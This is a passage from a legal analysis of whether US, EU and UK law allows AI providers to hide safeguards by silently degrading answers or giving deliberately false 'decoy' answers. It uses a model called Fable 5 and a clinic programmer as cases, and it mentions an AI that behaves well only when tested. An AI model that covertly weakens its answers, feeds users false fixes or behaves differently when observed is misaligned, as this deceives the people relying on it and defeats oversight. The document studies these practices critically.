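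Anthropic might have avoided the problem by stating in the launch post, next to its performance claims, that Fable 5 would give weaker answers about frontier AI development without flagging each one. Users would then not have assumed that an unflagged answer was the model's best. The precedents suggest that a prominent notice could be enough to keep silent degradation from being deceptive.

A disclaimer seems much less likely to work for decoys. A provider could announce that some of its answers are deliberately false, but it would then contradict the announcement by presenting each decoy as real help. Many of Corpay's disclaimers had the same defect. Its advertisements named well-known fuel brands that accepted the card, but the small print excluded those brands from the discount.

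### Unfairness, and where security counts

The FTC can also act against an unfair practice, whether or not it misleads anyone. Under the statute, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Rosenbaum stressed that all three conditions are mandatory.

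A case about Fable 5 would be weakest on injury. In its 1980 statement on unfairness, the FTC wrote that it isn't concerned with trivial or speculative harm, though a small harm to many people can be substantial. Anthropic's hidden limits were short-lived and have no known victim. The clinic would have a stronger case if thieves stole its patients' records through a flaw that the model had deliberately not reported.

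Users can hardly avoid an injury they can't detect. The FTC once relied on similar reasoning to regulate home insulation. Buyers couldn't avoid a bad choice without a standard measure of how well insulation worked, so the FTC required sellers to test it by a set method and disclose the result. A provider could answer that careful users check important answers elsewhere, which is a fair point about a bank's security team but less convincing for a clinic with one programmer.

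At the last step, a provider could ask the FTC or a court to weigh the security benefit, since fewer successful cyberattacks would benefit consumers. But it would have to show how much secrecy added to that benefit. If, to use invented numbers, a visible fallback stopped 90 attacks out of 100 and silent degradation stopped 95, only the extra five would count in favour of hiding the safeguard. The provider could also count the innocent people it no longer had to restrict, if Anthropic is right that hidden safeguards can be narrower. The FTC or court would weigh these benefits against the harm to innocent users who relied on weakened answers.

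Some of Anthropic's reasons fit this test badly. Protecting America's lead in advanced chips may benefit the country, but Anthropic would have to explain how consumers share in that benefit. A limit on helping other AI developers could also reduce competition, which would count against Anthropic.

Deception law has no such balancing step, so the FTC wouldn't have to argue about how many attacks the secrecy prevented. That would give it good reason to bring a deception claim where it can.

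### Three companies that hid a restriction

The closest FTC precedent is its case against AT&T. In 2011 AT&T began slowing the connections of customers on "unlimited" data plans, in some cases after they had used only two gigabytes in a month. The FTC (2014) alleged that the company had slowed the connections of at least 3.5 million customers a total of more than 25 million times, often by 80 to 90 percent.

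The FTC made two claims against AT&T, according to Ad Law Access' *FTC Claims that AT&T Failed to Deliver on ‘Unlimited’ Data Promises* (2014). It called the company's advertising deceptive because AT&T hadn't adequately disclosed that it slowed customers' data. It also called the slowdown unfair because AT&T had changed the terms during customers' contracts and then charged them a fee if they left. An AI provider that weakened its model for people on annual plans could face both claims.

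AT&T had a legitimate reason to slow some customers' service, since heavy users were straining its network. Its contracts also let it modify or end the service of customers whose data use harmed the network, according to The Daily Signal's *Was It Right for AT&T to Slow Down Some Customers’ Internet Speed*. The company insisted that it had been open about the programme through notices on bills, a widely reported press release and text messages to customers before it slowed their service. The FTC still sued AT&T, although this was more notice than Anthropic gave the users of Fable 5.

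No court decided whether AT&T had deceived anyone. The 2018 appeal ruling addressed whether the FTC had authority over a phone company (Justia, *FTC V. AT&T Mobility, LLC*, 2018). AT&T settled in 2019 for $60 million, which went to partial refunds. The FTC announced that AT&T could no longer advertise the speed or amount of its data without prominently disclosing any important restriction. In guidance for other businesses, the FTC said the disclosure must appear close to the claim. Neither the announcement nor the guidance mentions a duty to alert customers each time their connection slows, which lends some support to the idea that a good policy notice can be enough.

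Comcast, an internet provider, came closer to using a decoy. When customers uploaded files through programs such as BitTorrent, Comcast's equipment sent forged "reset packets", signals that tell a computer to end a connection. These appeared to come from the computer at the other end, so the customer's software behaved as though that computer had ended the connection.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), a different agency from the FTC, ruled against Comcast in August 2008 and ordered it to stop and to disclose how it managed its network. A federal appeals court threw out the order in 2010 because the FCC lacked authority to issue it, without deciding whether Comcast had misled its customers. Comcast separately agreed to pay up to $16 million to settle a class action, without admitting wrongdoing. Comcast's conduct closely resembles giving a decoy answer, but the case is weak authority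 because it produced no lasting ruling on deception and didn't involve Section 5.

In 2017 Apple released software that slowed some older iPhones when their batteries could no longer supply enough power. The restriction was partly for the owners' benefit, because the phones might otherwise shut down without warning, but Apple didn't clearly tell owners about it. Late that year users discovered the slowdown by comparing the speeds of phones with old and new batteries. Apple confirmed it, apologised and cut the price of a replacement battery from $79 to $29.

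Apple's secrecy might have led some owners to buy a new phone because they didn't know that a new battery would restore the old one's speed. In 2020 the company agreed to pay up to $500 million to settle a class action by customers and another $113 million to settle with more than 30 states. It admitted no wrongdoing in either settlement. Apple had a good reason for slowing the phones, which was to prevent sudden shutdowns, so a good safety reason may not protect an AI provider from similar claims.

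All three companies were caught because customers could see or measure that something was wrong. AT&T received thousands of complaints about slow speeds. Users have no comparable way to measure whether an AI provider has weakened an answer to a difficult question.

### What the FTC could obtain

The FTC might recover very little money from a case about Fable 5. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which the FTC normally uses to go straight to federal court, doesn't allow it to recover money for consumers. That is why the FTC won an order against Corpay but no refunds. The FTC has other ways to seek money, but they are slower and apply to fewer cases.

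Another difficulty is that Anthropic stopped using the hidden safeguard within days, while Section 13(b) applies when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. Rosenbaum notes that appeals courts disagree about what this wording requires. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and nearby states, requires existing or impending violations. The Ninth Circuit, which includes California, has allowed a case over past conduct that was likely to recur. The FTC would therefore do better in California, but it would still have to persuade a judge that Anthropic was likely to hide a safeguard again.

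### State law, with California as the example

Customers can't sue under Section 5, but they can use state consumer laws. Every state has some form of these laws, and state attorneys general also enforce them. Three of California's are relevant here.

The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove that a practice is fraudulent, a plaintiff needs to show only that it is likely to deceive members of the public. The False Advertising Law bans statements that a business knows, or with reasonable care should know, to be untrue or misleading. The Consumers Legal Remedies Act bans specific practices, including false claims about the characteristics or quality of goods and services.

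The attorney general can sue under the first two without finding anyone who lost money, and can seek penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 10,000 secretly weakened answers as a violation, the maximum would be $25 million, though courts have broad discretion in counting violations.

Under the first two laws, a private plaintiff must also show that she lost money or property because of the practice. The California Supreme Court held in *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011) that a buyer meets this requirement if she relied on a false label and wouldn't otherwise have bought the product. A Fable 5 subscriber could try the same argument about the launch post, but only if she had seen it or something like it. In a class action under the Unfair Competition Law, generally only the customers who lead the case must prove they relied on the claim. A successful plaintiff can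 get back money she paid and ask for an order to stop the practice, but can't recover damages for other losses, such as the cost of a security breach.

The Consumers Legal Remedies Act allows damages, but only for individuals who buy for personal, family or household use. That would exclude the clinic and probably most organisations affected by Fable 5's hidden safeguard. California courts have also barred some companies from suing under the Unfair Competition Law over contracts that don't involve ordinary consumers. So an AI developer with a negotiated contract could count as a consumer for the FTC but still have no claim of its own under these statutes.

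Proof may be the biggest obstacle for private plaintiffs. Customers can sometimes measure a general decline. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Turning Down the Thinking* describes how Stella Laurenzo, a senior AI director at the chip company AMD, analysed months of her Claude Code logs and found that the model's median amount of "thinking" had fallen by roughly 70% between January and March 2026. That drop was large enough to show up across her work, but a safeguard triggered as rarely as Fable 5's hidden one would leave almost no trace in most customers' logs. An attorney general or the FTC can demand the provider's internal records before filing a case, while a customer usually has to make a plausible claim in court before she can see them.

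## Would the FTC's 2026 proposal on steered AI outputs reach safety measures?

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy on AI companies that secretly steer their models' answers. The agency was mainly worried about political bias, but its reasoning would also cover many hidden safety measures. A footnote exempts some of them, and a provider could plausibly use it to defend a hidden limit on help with hacking. The footnote probably wouldn't protect the restriction concerning AI development that Anthropic hid in Fable 5, and it almost certainly wouldn't protect a decoy answer. A free-speech defence would probably fail for decoys too.

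### What the FTC proposed

The proposal began as a move against state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the FTC to address state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC (2026) gave Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as an example. That law can make AI companies liable for discrimination caused by how customers use their products, according to Stanford Law School's *When (or How) Principles Can Become Law* (2026). The FTC feared that companies would quietly skew their models' answers to avoid liability, and it argued that federal law overrides a state law that pushes them to deceive customers.

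The FTC's commissioners voted 2–0 to seek public comment on a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The proposal appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 7 July.

The FTC argues that AI companies' advertising has led people to believe that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow, so customers expect a genuine attempt at what they asked for. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) quotes the FTC's conclusion that a company that steers its system "toward unexpected objectives" is likely to deceive customers unless it adequately discloses this. The company's motive makes no difference, and Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the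 FTC's examples of possible motives include a developer's own policy preferences.

Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the FTC's earlier AI cases mostly concerned exaggerated claims about what a product could do. One company had claimed that its chatbot could replace a lawyer. The new theory fits a hidden safeguard better, because the product may be as capable as advertised but the company limits what it does. An engineer who asked Fable 5 how to train a model across many machines wanted the best method, but Anthropic wanted to limit her progress and didn't tell her. This is steering in the FTC's sense, whether Anthropic's reason was safety or competition.

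A company could avoid liability by disclosing what it does, but the FTC would not accept fine print. *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), a joint submission by those two digital-rights groups and EFF, says the disclosure would have to become more "persistent and prominent" the further the system departs from what users expect. Users must also be able to tell that the company is putting other objectives ahead of theirs, according to an FTC summary reprinted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

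The paragraph on page 13 of Anthropic's system card would almost certainly fail that test. A permanent policy notice beside the chat box, stating that Fable 5 deliberately gives limited help with frontier AI development, might pass. The FTC seems to want companies to disclose what their systems prioritise, and it doesn't appear to require a notice with each affected answer.

As of early December 2026, the FTC is not known to have finalised, changed or withdrawn the proposal. Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026), an entry in a tracker of technology rules, shows the FTC processing comments after the 31 July deadline for submitting them.

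Even a final version would have limited force. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) says a policy statement is normally the least binding kind of guidance an agency issues. Sayyed adds that since *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision, courts interpret Section 5 without deferring to the FTC. The proposal is therefore mainly a guide to the cases the FTC might bring. The FTC could sue over a hidden safeguard even without the proposal, and an exemption in a footnote wouldn't stop a state attorney general or a customer from suing under state law.

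### Would footnote 40 cover a hidden limit?

Sayyed, who directed the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, reports that footnote 40 exempts both refusals to produce unprotected content and restrictions that a company imposes for cybersecurity. "Unprotected" presumably means not protected by the First Amendment, such as fraud or speech integral to a crime. Sayyed paraphrases the footnote, and its exact wording could matter a good deal to a provider relying on it.

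The exemption for refusals wouldn't help a provider that silently degrades its output or supplies a decoy. Someone who receives a refusal knows she didn't get what she asked for, but in these cases the provider appears to comply.

The exemption for cybersecurity limits is more promising. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags the clinic's programmer as a thief and the model leaves out the serious flaw. The provider has limited its answer for cybersecurity reasons. It could also argue that the exemption must cover some undisclosed limits, because a company that properly disclosed a limit wouldn't need an exemption.

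The FTC could reasonably reply that the exemption has a purpose even if it covers only limits that users can see when they run into them. It would protect a provider that refuses to write an exploit but never advertised that it refuses such requests. This reading also fits better with the rest of the proposal, which is directed against undisclosed steering. A provider that silently degraded answers about hacking could still plausibly argue that the exemption covers it.

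The provider would have a much weaker cybersecurity argument for a decoy. If the model gives the programmer a repair that fixes nothing, the provider has supplied a false answer as well as limiting its help. The provider could say that it was trying to waste a thief's time, but the clinic would be less secure as a result, which makes "cybersecurity" an awkward description.

Sayyed objects that the exemption doesn't follow from deception law. An undisclosed safety refusal steers a user away from her objective just as an undisclosed political aim does, so he thinks both should require disclosure or neither should, unless evidence shows that consumers expect one and not the other. He is right about hidden limits. A visible refusal is different because the user learns from it that the model isn't pursuing her objective. The FTC could defend its exemption on that basis, but the exemption then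 couldn't cover limits that users can't see.

### Biology, copying and rival AI developers

Sayyed's summary of the footnote doesn't mention biology. A provider would have to argue that the content was unprotected, which might work for instructions given to someone planning an attack. But much of what a biology classifier catches is ordinary science, as Anthropic's retraining of its own classifier showed. The exemption for unprotected content also applies only to refusals, so it probably wouldn't cover a hidden limit on biology help.

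Oddly, the FTC might then tolerate a hidden limit on help with hacking but not on help with biological weapons, which could kill far more people. A provider would do better to argue that the FTC accepts that AI systems pursue several objectives at once, often in ways users expect. Most people would expect a model to withhold instructions for making a dangerous virus, but a biologist would not expect it to give her a laboratory protocol with a deliberate error in one step.

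Measures against distillation, the copying of a model through its answers, look more like protection of intellectual property than security, because a copier takes commercial value without necessarily breaking into anything. A provider could still describe them as security for its own systems. *Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), from a trade group for small software companies, lists cybersecurity and intellectual property as separate considerations in designing an AI system. The fake tools in Claude Code's leaked source may fall outside the proposal, because they were apparently not meant to change the answer the customer received.

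The exemption fits Fable 5's hidden safeguard least well. Questions about training infrastructure are lawful, and the safeguard wasn't meant to prevent cyberattacks. Anthropic worried that other developers would build dangerous systems, which is a safety reason, but Sayyed reports no general exemption for safety. Anthropic also wanted to enforce its ban on competing models and protect America's lead in advanced chips. These reasons resemble the commercial and policy motives that the FTC considers irrelevant.

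Anthropic could argue that the FTC was concerned with ideology, because its press release describes companies that pursue "undisclosed ideological objectives" and the proposal's examples are political. But the sentence about "unexpected objectives" isn't limited to ideology, and would apply equally to a commercial aim that users didn't expect.

### Mistakes and unfairness

Footnote 46 distinguishes deliberate steering from hallucinations that result from the limits of the technology. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) explains that hallucinations don't by themselves raise a Section 5 concern. ACT supports the distinction but adds that a company may still break the law by misrepresenting how often its model hallucinates or how serious the errors are.

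A decoy clearly counts as steering. It is harder to classify a false statement invented by a model that the provider deliberately weakened. The provider would call the statement a hallucination, but the footnote concerns the limits of the technology, and here the provider chose to make the model less reliable than the technology allowed. The FTC could fairly treat the error as a consequence of steering if it could show that the unweakened model would probably have avoided it.

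In footnote 45, the FTC takes no position on whether undisclosed steering is also unfair. Under the unfairness test, a provider could count the security benefits of hiding a safeguard, and Sayyed expects cybersecurity and safety to weigh in the provider's favour. He also warns that competing products don't make an injury avoidable if users can't easily detect the practice.

### The commenters' objections

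Several critics dispute the idea that an AI model has a correct output that a company can depart from. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that the FTC misunderstands how companies build these systems. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF explain that a newly trained model only reproduces patterns in language. Developers make it useful through further training, which involves human judgments about what makes a good answer, so the FTC can't order them to return to an unaltered version. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) predicts that companies will complain about undefined terms such as "accuracy" and "best output".

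This objection is strong when the question is whether a chatbot is politically neutral, but much weaker for a hidden safeguard, where the obvious baseline is the answer the same model would have given with the safeguard off. An investigator could run the request both ways and compare the results, provided the company had kept the model and its settings.

Sayyed also objects that the FTC assumed what consumers expect. The FTC's main evidence is that more than 90% of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them. He argues that this may show that people rely on the answers, but not what they believe about how companies train their models. He also notes that the FTC's only evidence of companies secretly training models to distort facts is a news story about one employee's remarks.

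He suggests that the FTC gather evidence under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it order companies to answer questions about their business. It could ask each large provider whether it has ever weakened answers without telling the user, how often, and on what subjects.

ACT wants the FTC not to hold developers liable merely for filtering or declining content for safety, provided they clearly disclose this "at or near the point of use". It accepts that companies may violate Section 5 by "secretly degrading the accuracy consumers were led to expect" for undisclosed commercial or ideological ends. It doesn't say how it would treat secret degradation for safety.

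ACT's members often build products on larger companies' models, so they could be victims of a hidden safeguard while also selling the affected product. ACT asks the FTC not to hold such deployers liable for undisclosed features of a model that they neither control nor describe to customers. This seems fair, because a company that built a coding assistant on Fable 5 in June 2026 could have unknowingly passed weakened answers to its customers.

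### Can a provider claim editorial freedom?

The First Amendment limits the FTC's power to sue over speech. A provider could argue that its model's answers are the provider's own speech and that deciding what goes into them is editorial judgment, like a newspaper's.

Its best authority would be *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about state laws regulating social-media companies. The Court explained that platforms' selection and arrangement of other people's posts is protected expression, and that the government may not correct a mix of views it considers biased. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) argues that AI companies exercise similar judgment when they choose training material and set policies for their models' answers.

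Sayyed is more cautious because *Moody* didn't decide how the First Amendment applies to AI. In a separate opinion, Justice Barrett questioned whether a person has made an expressive choice when a platform leaves decisions about removing posts to a language model. Her doubt applies less to a hidden safeguard, because people at the company decided how to treat flagged users, but it isn't obvious what they were expressing. A social-media feed is a collection that the platform presents to its users, whereas a provider that secretly omits a security flaw from one customer's code review doesn't seem to be presenting a view about anything. Still, the Supreme Court doesn't require protected speech to carry a clear message, so a court might accept this part of the defence.

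If it does, the speech doesn't automatically lose protection for being false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), a man had falsely claimed at a public meeting to have received the Medal of Honor, and the leading opinion rejected a general exception for false statements. Fraud, however, is a traditional exception, and Sayyed points out that the Supreme Court recognised this again in *Chiles v. Salazar* in March 2026.

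A decoy answer looks much more like fraud than like Alvarez's boast. According to ICLE's summary, fraud generally requires a material falsehood, knowledge that it is false, intent that someone rely on it, justified reliance and a resulting injury. The provider knows that the repair it gives the clinic is useless, and it wants the user to believe the repair works. If thieves then get in through the unrepaired flaw, there is also an injury.

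The provider would probably contest reliance. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, which ICLE quotes, users should not rely on outputs without confirming them independently. That warning is probably no better a defense for a deliberate falsehood here than under Section 5.

Silent degradation is harder to call fraud if everything in the answer is true. An omission counts as fraud only if the provider had a duty to disclose the missing information, or if leaving it out made something else the provider said misleading.

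ICLE also cites the Supreme Court's warning in *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* that the government can't escape the First Amendment just by labelling a case "fraud". It must prove more than a false statement. Section 5 doesn't require intent, so if the FTC sued over an honest error in a model's answer, it might be punishing protected speech. With a decoy, the provider's instructions to the model could prove intent.

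The FTC could avoid much of this difficulty by suing over what the provider told customers about its product. Advertising is commercial speech, which gets less protection, and a company has no right to mislead people with it. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) argue in *Comments of TechFreedom* that the FTC can't police an AI company's claims of accuracy without policing accuracy itself. They cite FTC chairman Timothy Muris, who declined in 2004 to act on a complaint about Fox News' slogan "Fair and Balanced". He saw "no way to evaluate this petition without evaluating the content of the news".

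That is a good reason to keep the FTC away from political bias. But the FTC could judge a hidden safeguard without deciding whether an answer was balanced, or even good. It would need to find out whether the provider had switched on a safeguard for the user and what the provider had led her to believe.

Cases about books support this approach. In *Rodale Press* (1967), the FTC challenged a publisher's advertising for a health encyclopedia but not the truth of the book's contents. In *FTC v. Agora Financial* (2021), as Szóka and colleagues describe, a federal court declined to assess whether scientific evidence supported a book's diabetes advice but found two misrepresentations in the advertising. By analogy, a court might stop the FTC from judging what Claude writes about training infrastructure but let it sue over a launch post that described visible safeguards and omitted the hidden one.

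Editorial freedom is a much better defence for a provider that openly refuses than for one that misleads users. If the government ordered Anthropic to help other companies build advanced models, Anthropic could argue under *Moody* that the order forced it to speak, so it doesn't need to mislead anyone to keep its editorial freedom.

A provider could also object to an order to disclose its safeguards. In commercial settings, the government can generally compel companies to disclose only "purely factual and uncontroversial" information. The three digital-rights groups think the FTC's proposal fails this test because a company would have to announce that it had put ideology ahead of accuracy, a claim the company might sincerely deny. A notice reading "We limited this answer" would be much easier to defend because it describes only what the company did.

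The groups suggest that the government might instead require companies to publish their system prompts, the standing instructions they give their models. In a 2026 study they cite, 89% of participants supported some openness of this kind. But publishing system prompts would reveal only some hidden safeguards, because two of the methods Anthropic listed for Fable 5, steering vectors and retraining a small part of the model, can work without changing the system prompt.

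## Do European and British rules forbid it?

Consumer law in the European Union and Britain very probably forbids giving decoy answers to people who subscribe for private purposes, and it probably forbids silent degradation on facts like those of Fable 5. Consumer law doesn't protect the clinic's programmer, because she uses the model for work. The EU's AI Act covers her, but its ban on deceptive AI applies only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely. No European or British court appears to have ruled on either practice.

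### A subscriber at home

The main EU rule is in *Directive 2005/29/EC*, usually called the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. It covers how businesses treat consumers, meaning people who act outside their trade or profession. A directive sets goals that member states must meet through their own laws, so a French subscriber would rely on the French law that implements it.

Suppose a man pays for Claude at home and trains small language models as a hobby. He asks Fable 5 how to spread the training across several machines. The hidden safeguard wrongly classifies him as a rival developer and weakens the answer.

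Under Article 6 of the Directive, a business misleads consumers if it gives them false information, or if it presents accurate information in a way that would probably leave an ordinary customer with a false impression. The deception must concern something on a list that includes the product's main characteristics, such as its benefits and risks. It must also be likely to cause a "transactional decision" that the consumer would not otherwise have taken.

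The launch post fits this description quite well, because in it Anthropic promised to announce every switch to a weaker model. That suggested that an answer without a notice was the best Fable 5 could do. Answer quality is surely a main characteristic of an AI subscription.

Article 7 of the Directive also covers omissions. A business misleads consumers if it leaves out material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision. The article allows for the limits of the medium, which might help a company with a ten-second radio advertisement. It wouldn't help an AI provider much, because a chat window has room for a one-line notice.

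The Directive's "transactional decision" test is narrower than American law in one respect. The FTC also considers how a buyer uses a product, whereas the European definition covers only decisions about buying, paying for, keeping or disposing of a product, or using a contractual right. The hobbyist's decision to follow bad advice is therefore not enough. But he also decides each month whether to keep paying, and he might have cancelled if he had known. The Directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, extend the ban to practices that occur after the consumer has signed the contract and while the business is performing it, so the provider can't defend itself on the ground that he subscribed before it weakened anything.

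The provider's better argument is that the average subscriber never asks about training infrastructure, so knowing about the safeguard wouldn't change that person's decision. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has made this argument harder to win. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a cable company gave a customer the wrong end date for the period he had paid for, and he faced an extra charge as a result. The Court held that this could be a misleading practice even though it affected only one customer, the company hadn't meant to deceive him, and he could have found the right date himself. By analogy, a provider can't rely on how rarely its safeguard operates, or on a paragraph in a system card that the customer could have found.

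Good motives probably won't excuse a provider either. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), a travel agency advertised exclusive access to hotels that had promised it exclusivity, but the hotels then let a competitor book rooms. The Court held that the claim could be misleading even if the agency had taken proper care. A provider that deliberately misled its customers for security reasons is in a weaker position than a business that broke the rule despite being honest and careful.

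Regulators have an even easier case against a decoy answer, because the provider supplies something worthless and presents it as the service the customer pays for.

The Directive's weakness is that it protects only consumers. Anthropic estimated the effect of its hidden safeguard on organisations, and many of the people affected were presumably at work. A separate EU directive protects businesses from misleading advertising. An AI company could use it to complain about the launch post, but it is poorly suited to a complaint about a single bad answer.

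### The British version

In Britain, the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* mostly replaced the 2008 regulations that had implemented the Directive, according to CMS's *The other DMCC consumer law changes no-one is talking about*. Section 226 covers misleading actions and section 227 misleading omissions, and the test is again whether the practice is likely to change the average consumer's transactional decision. MyLawyer's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* explains that such decisions include keeping or cancelling a product, and choosing not to act. The hobbyist would therefore have much the same case in Britain as under the Directive.

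Enforcement has changed more than the substantive rules. Honey, in *The Digital Markets Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, describes the powers that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gained on 6 April 2025. The CMA used to need a court to find that a company had broken consumer law. It can now decide this itself and fine the company up to £300,000 or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

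The CMA can also fine a company for conduct that has already stopped, so Anthropic's quick reversal wouldn't be the obstacle that it is for the FTC. Under the Act, a single act or omission can harm the collective interests of consumers, so two days of hidden limits could be enough. The CMA can act against an American provider if its conduct has a sufficient connection with the United Kingdom, which selling subscriptions to British consumers should establish. A reversal within days, an apology and the lack of any known victim would still be good reasons for a small fine, or none.

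### When deception becomes a prohibited use of AI

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. Article 5(1)(a) bans certain AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

- someone places the AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it;
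- the system uses a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique;
- the technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- the distorted behaviour causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The guidelines don't bind the courts, but national regulators will probably start from them. Suppose the clinic is in Dublin and its programmer receives the decoy repair. A provider that sells its model in Ireland has placed it on the EU market.

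The decoy is also a deceptive technique, which the Commission describes as presenting false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people and influencing what they do. The Commission treats hallucinations differently, so a system that "incidentally" presents false information may escape the ban, especially if the provider has warned users and added safeguards, and if the system is neither used nor intended for sensitive work such as health care. If a provider deliberately weakened its model and the model then invented something, the false information would be hard to call incidental.

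Silent degradation might also count as a deceptive technique. One of the Commission's examples is an AI system that learns to recognise when someone is testing it, behaves well during the test and then resumes its bad behaviour. That system can deceive without stating anything false, by behaving differently towards different people and hiding the difference, much as a hidden safeguard does.

The programmer's behaviour changes because she installs the repair and stops looking for flaws, when she would otherwise have hired a reviewer. The Commission considers a decision informed only if the person understands the available options and the risks of each. Her decision fails that test because she has a false belief about the most important risk. The AI Act is broader than consumer law here, since it protects any natural person, at work or at home, and the decision doesn't have to concern a purchase.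 The text doesn't exclude criminals, so the ban could in principle protect a thief who spends a week on a fake exploit.

In practice the thief would have no case, because a lost week and a failed theft are hardly significant harm. The Commission considers physical, psychological and financial harm, including how severe and reversible it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Harm to the clinic's patients could meet that standard if strangers obtained their medical records through the unrepaired flaw. The patients never used the model, but the ban covers harm to "another person". Harm to a guilty user could also meet the standard if a decoy recipe exploded, since the Commission counts injuries and deaths as significant.

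Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider sends 100,000 decoys a year, that a tenth go to innocent people and that one in a thousand of those people suffers a serious loss. The harm is unlikely for any one innocent recipient, but the provider should expect about ten serious losses a year. The Act doesn't specify whether to judge likelihood for each person or across the whole system. It bans placing a harmful system on the market, and the Commission treats the scale of the harm as relevant, which suggests judging across the whole system. A provider would reply that by this reasoning almost any widely used product is "reasonably likely" to cause significant harm to somebody.

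The Commission would also ask whether the provider could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. A provider that sets its classifier to catch requests it knows are probably harmless, as Anthropic does for cybersecurity, would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen flagging innocent users. Its case would be stronger if it used decoys only on accounts with strong evidence of abuse, and never where a false answer could hurt someone.

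Fable 5's hidden limits probably fell outside the ban. A weaker answer about training infrastructure could waste time and money, but no one has reported a serious loss. The Commission also wants regulators to interpret Article 5 narrowly because it carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may complain to the national authority, whether or not the violation affected them. This could matter a good deal for hidden safeguards, because a researcher who learns of one from a system card may never have received a weakened answer.

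### Is there room for security?

Article 5(1)(a) contains no exception for a company that deceives people to protect others. The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, but a chatbot on general sale isn't one of them.

The most helpful passage for a provider is an example in the Commission's guidelines about anti-phishing training. Phishing is the use of fake messages to steal passwords, and an employer may use AI to send its staff imitations of them. The imitations deceive the staff and change their behaviour, but the Commission considers them lawful under Article 5 because the deception is temporary, serves a beneficial purpose and causes no significant harm. A provider could make the same argument for a decoy that only wastes an attacker's time.

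The comparison fails for wrongly flagged users. An employee who clicks on the fake message normally learns soon afterwards that it was an exercise, and learning this is the purpose of the exercise. A decoy works only until the user finds out. The employee also benefits from the lesson, while the wrongly flagged programmer bears a risk for other people's safety.

The same difference appears in another of the Commission's examples, a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The Commission accepts some discomfort because the benefits to the users' health outweigh it. In both examples, the system benefits the person it influences. The guidelines don't describe a case in which a company significantly harms one user and defends itself by pointing to benefits for the public, and the wording of the ban provides no obvious basis for that defence.

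A provider could cite EU law as a reason to stop abuse, but it would find it hard to argue that the law left it no honest way to comply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. A provider whose system isn't meant for this can still break the ban if the outcome is foreseeable and it lacks reasonable safeguards. The safeguards suggested in the regulation's recitals include refusal training, filters on requests and outputs, restrictions on use, and systems for detecting abuse. Misleading the user is not among them, though the list is open and so doesn't rule out decoys.

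### Telling people that they face a machine

Article 50 of the AI Act imposes limited transparency duties. A provider must design its system so that people know they are interacting with an AI. It must also put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Businesses that use AI must tell people about deepfakes, emotion recognition and some published texts, according to the European Commission's summary.

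None of these duties covers the quality of an answer. A provider could display "You are interacting with an AI system" above every message, mark all its text correctly and still send the programmer a useless repair. It might not even have to display that label, because the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) use a coding assistant for professional developers as an example of a product so obviously artificial that users don't need to be told.

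The guidelines still indicate what European regulators consider proper notice. A disclosure only in terms and conditions, behind a link or in documentation is insufficient, though it may supplement a notice that people see while they use the system. A general statement such as "Services on this website use AI" is also inadequate if a site offers several services. If a regulator applied the same standard to hidden safeguards, a disclosure on page 13 of a system card would fail it. However, one prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough, with reminders in riskier settings such as health or financial advice. That supports the view that a policy notice could suffice for some restrictions if people saw it.

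Article 50 also exempts a system from revealing that it is an AI if the law authorises its use to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes. The Commission's examples include an AI undercover agent. The authorising law must specify the purposes and circumstances and protect the rights of third parties. The Commission explains the exemption in terms of police and other public authorities, and a provider acting on its own terms of service has no such authorisation. Even for the police, the exemption removes only the duty to reveal the AI and doesn't authorise false answers.

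According to the guidelines, consumer law still applies alongside Article 50, including the ban on misleading people about a product's main characteristics. Another directive requires businesses to explain those characteristics before a consumer signs up. Data-protection and platform law may give a flagged user further rights to information.

### What the provider must tell a deployer

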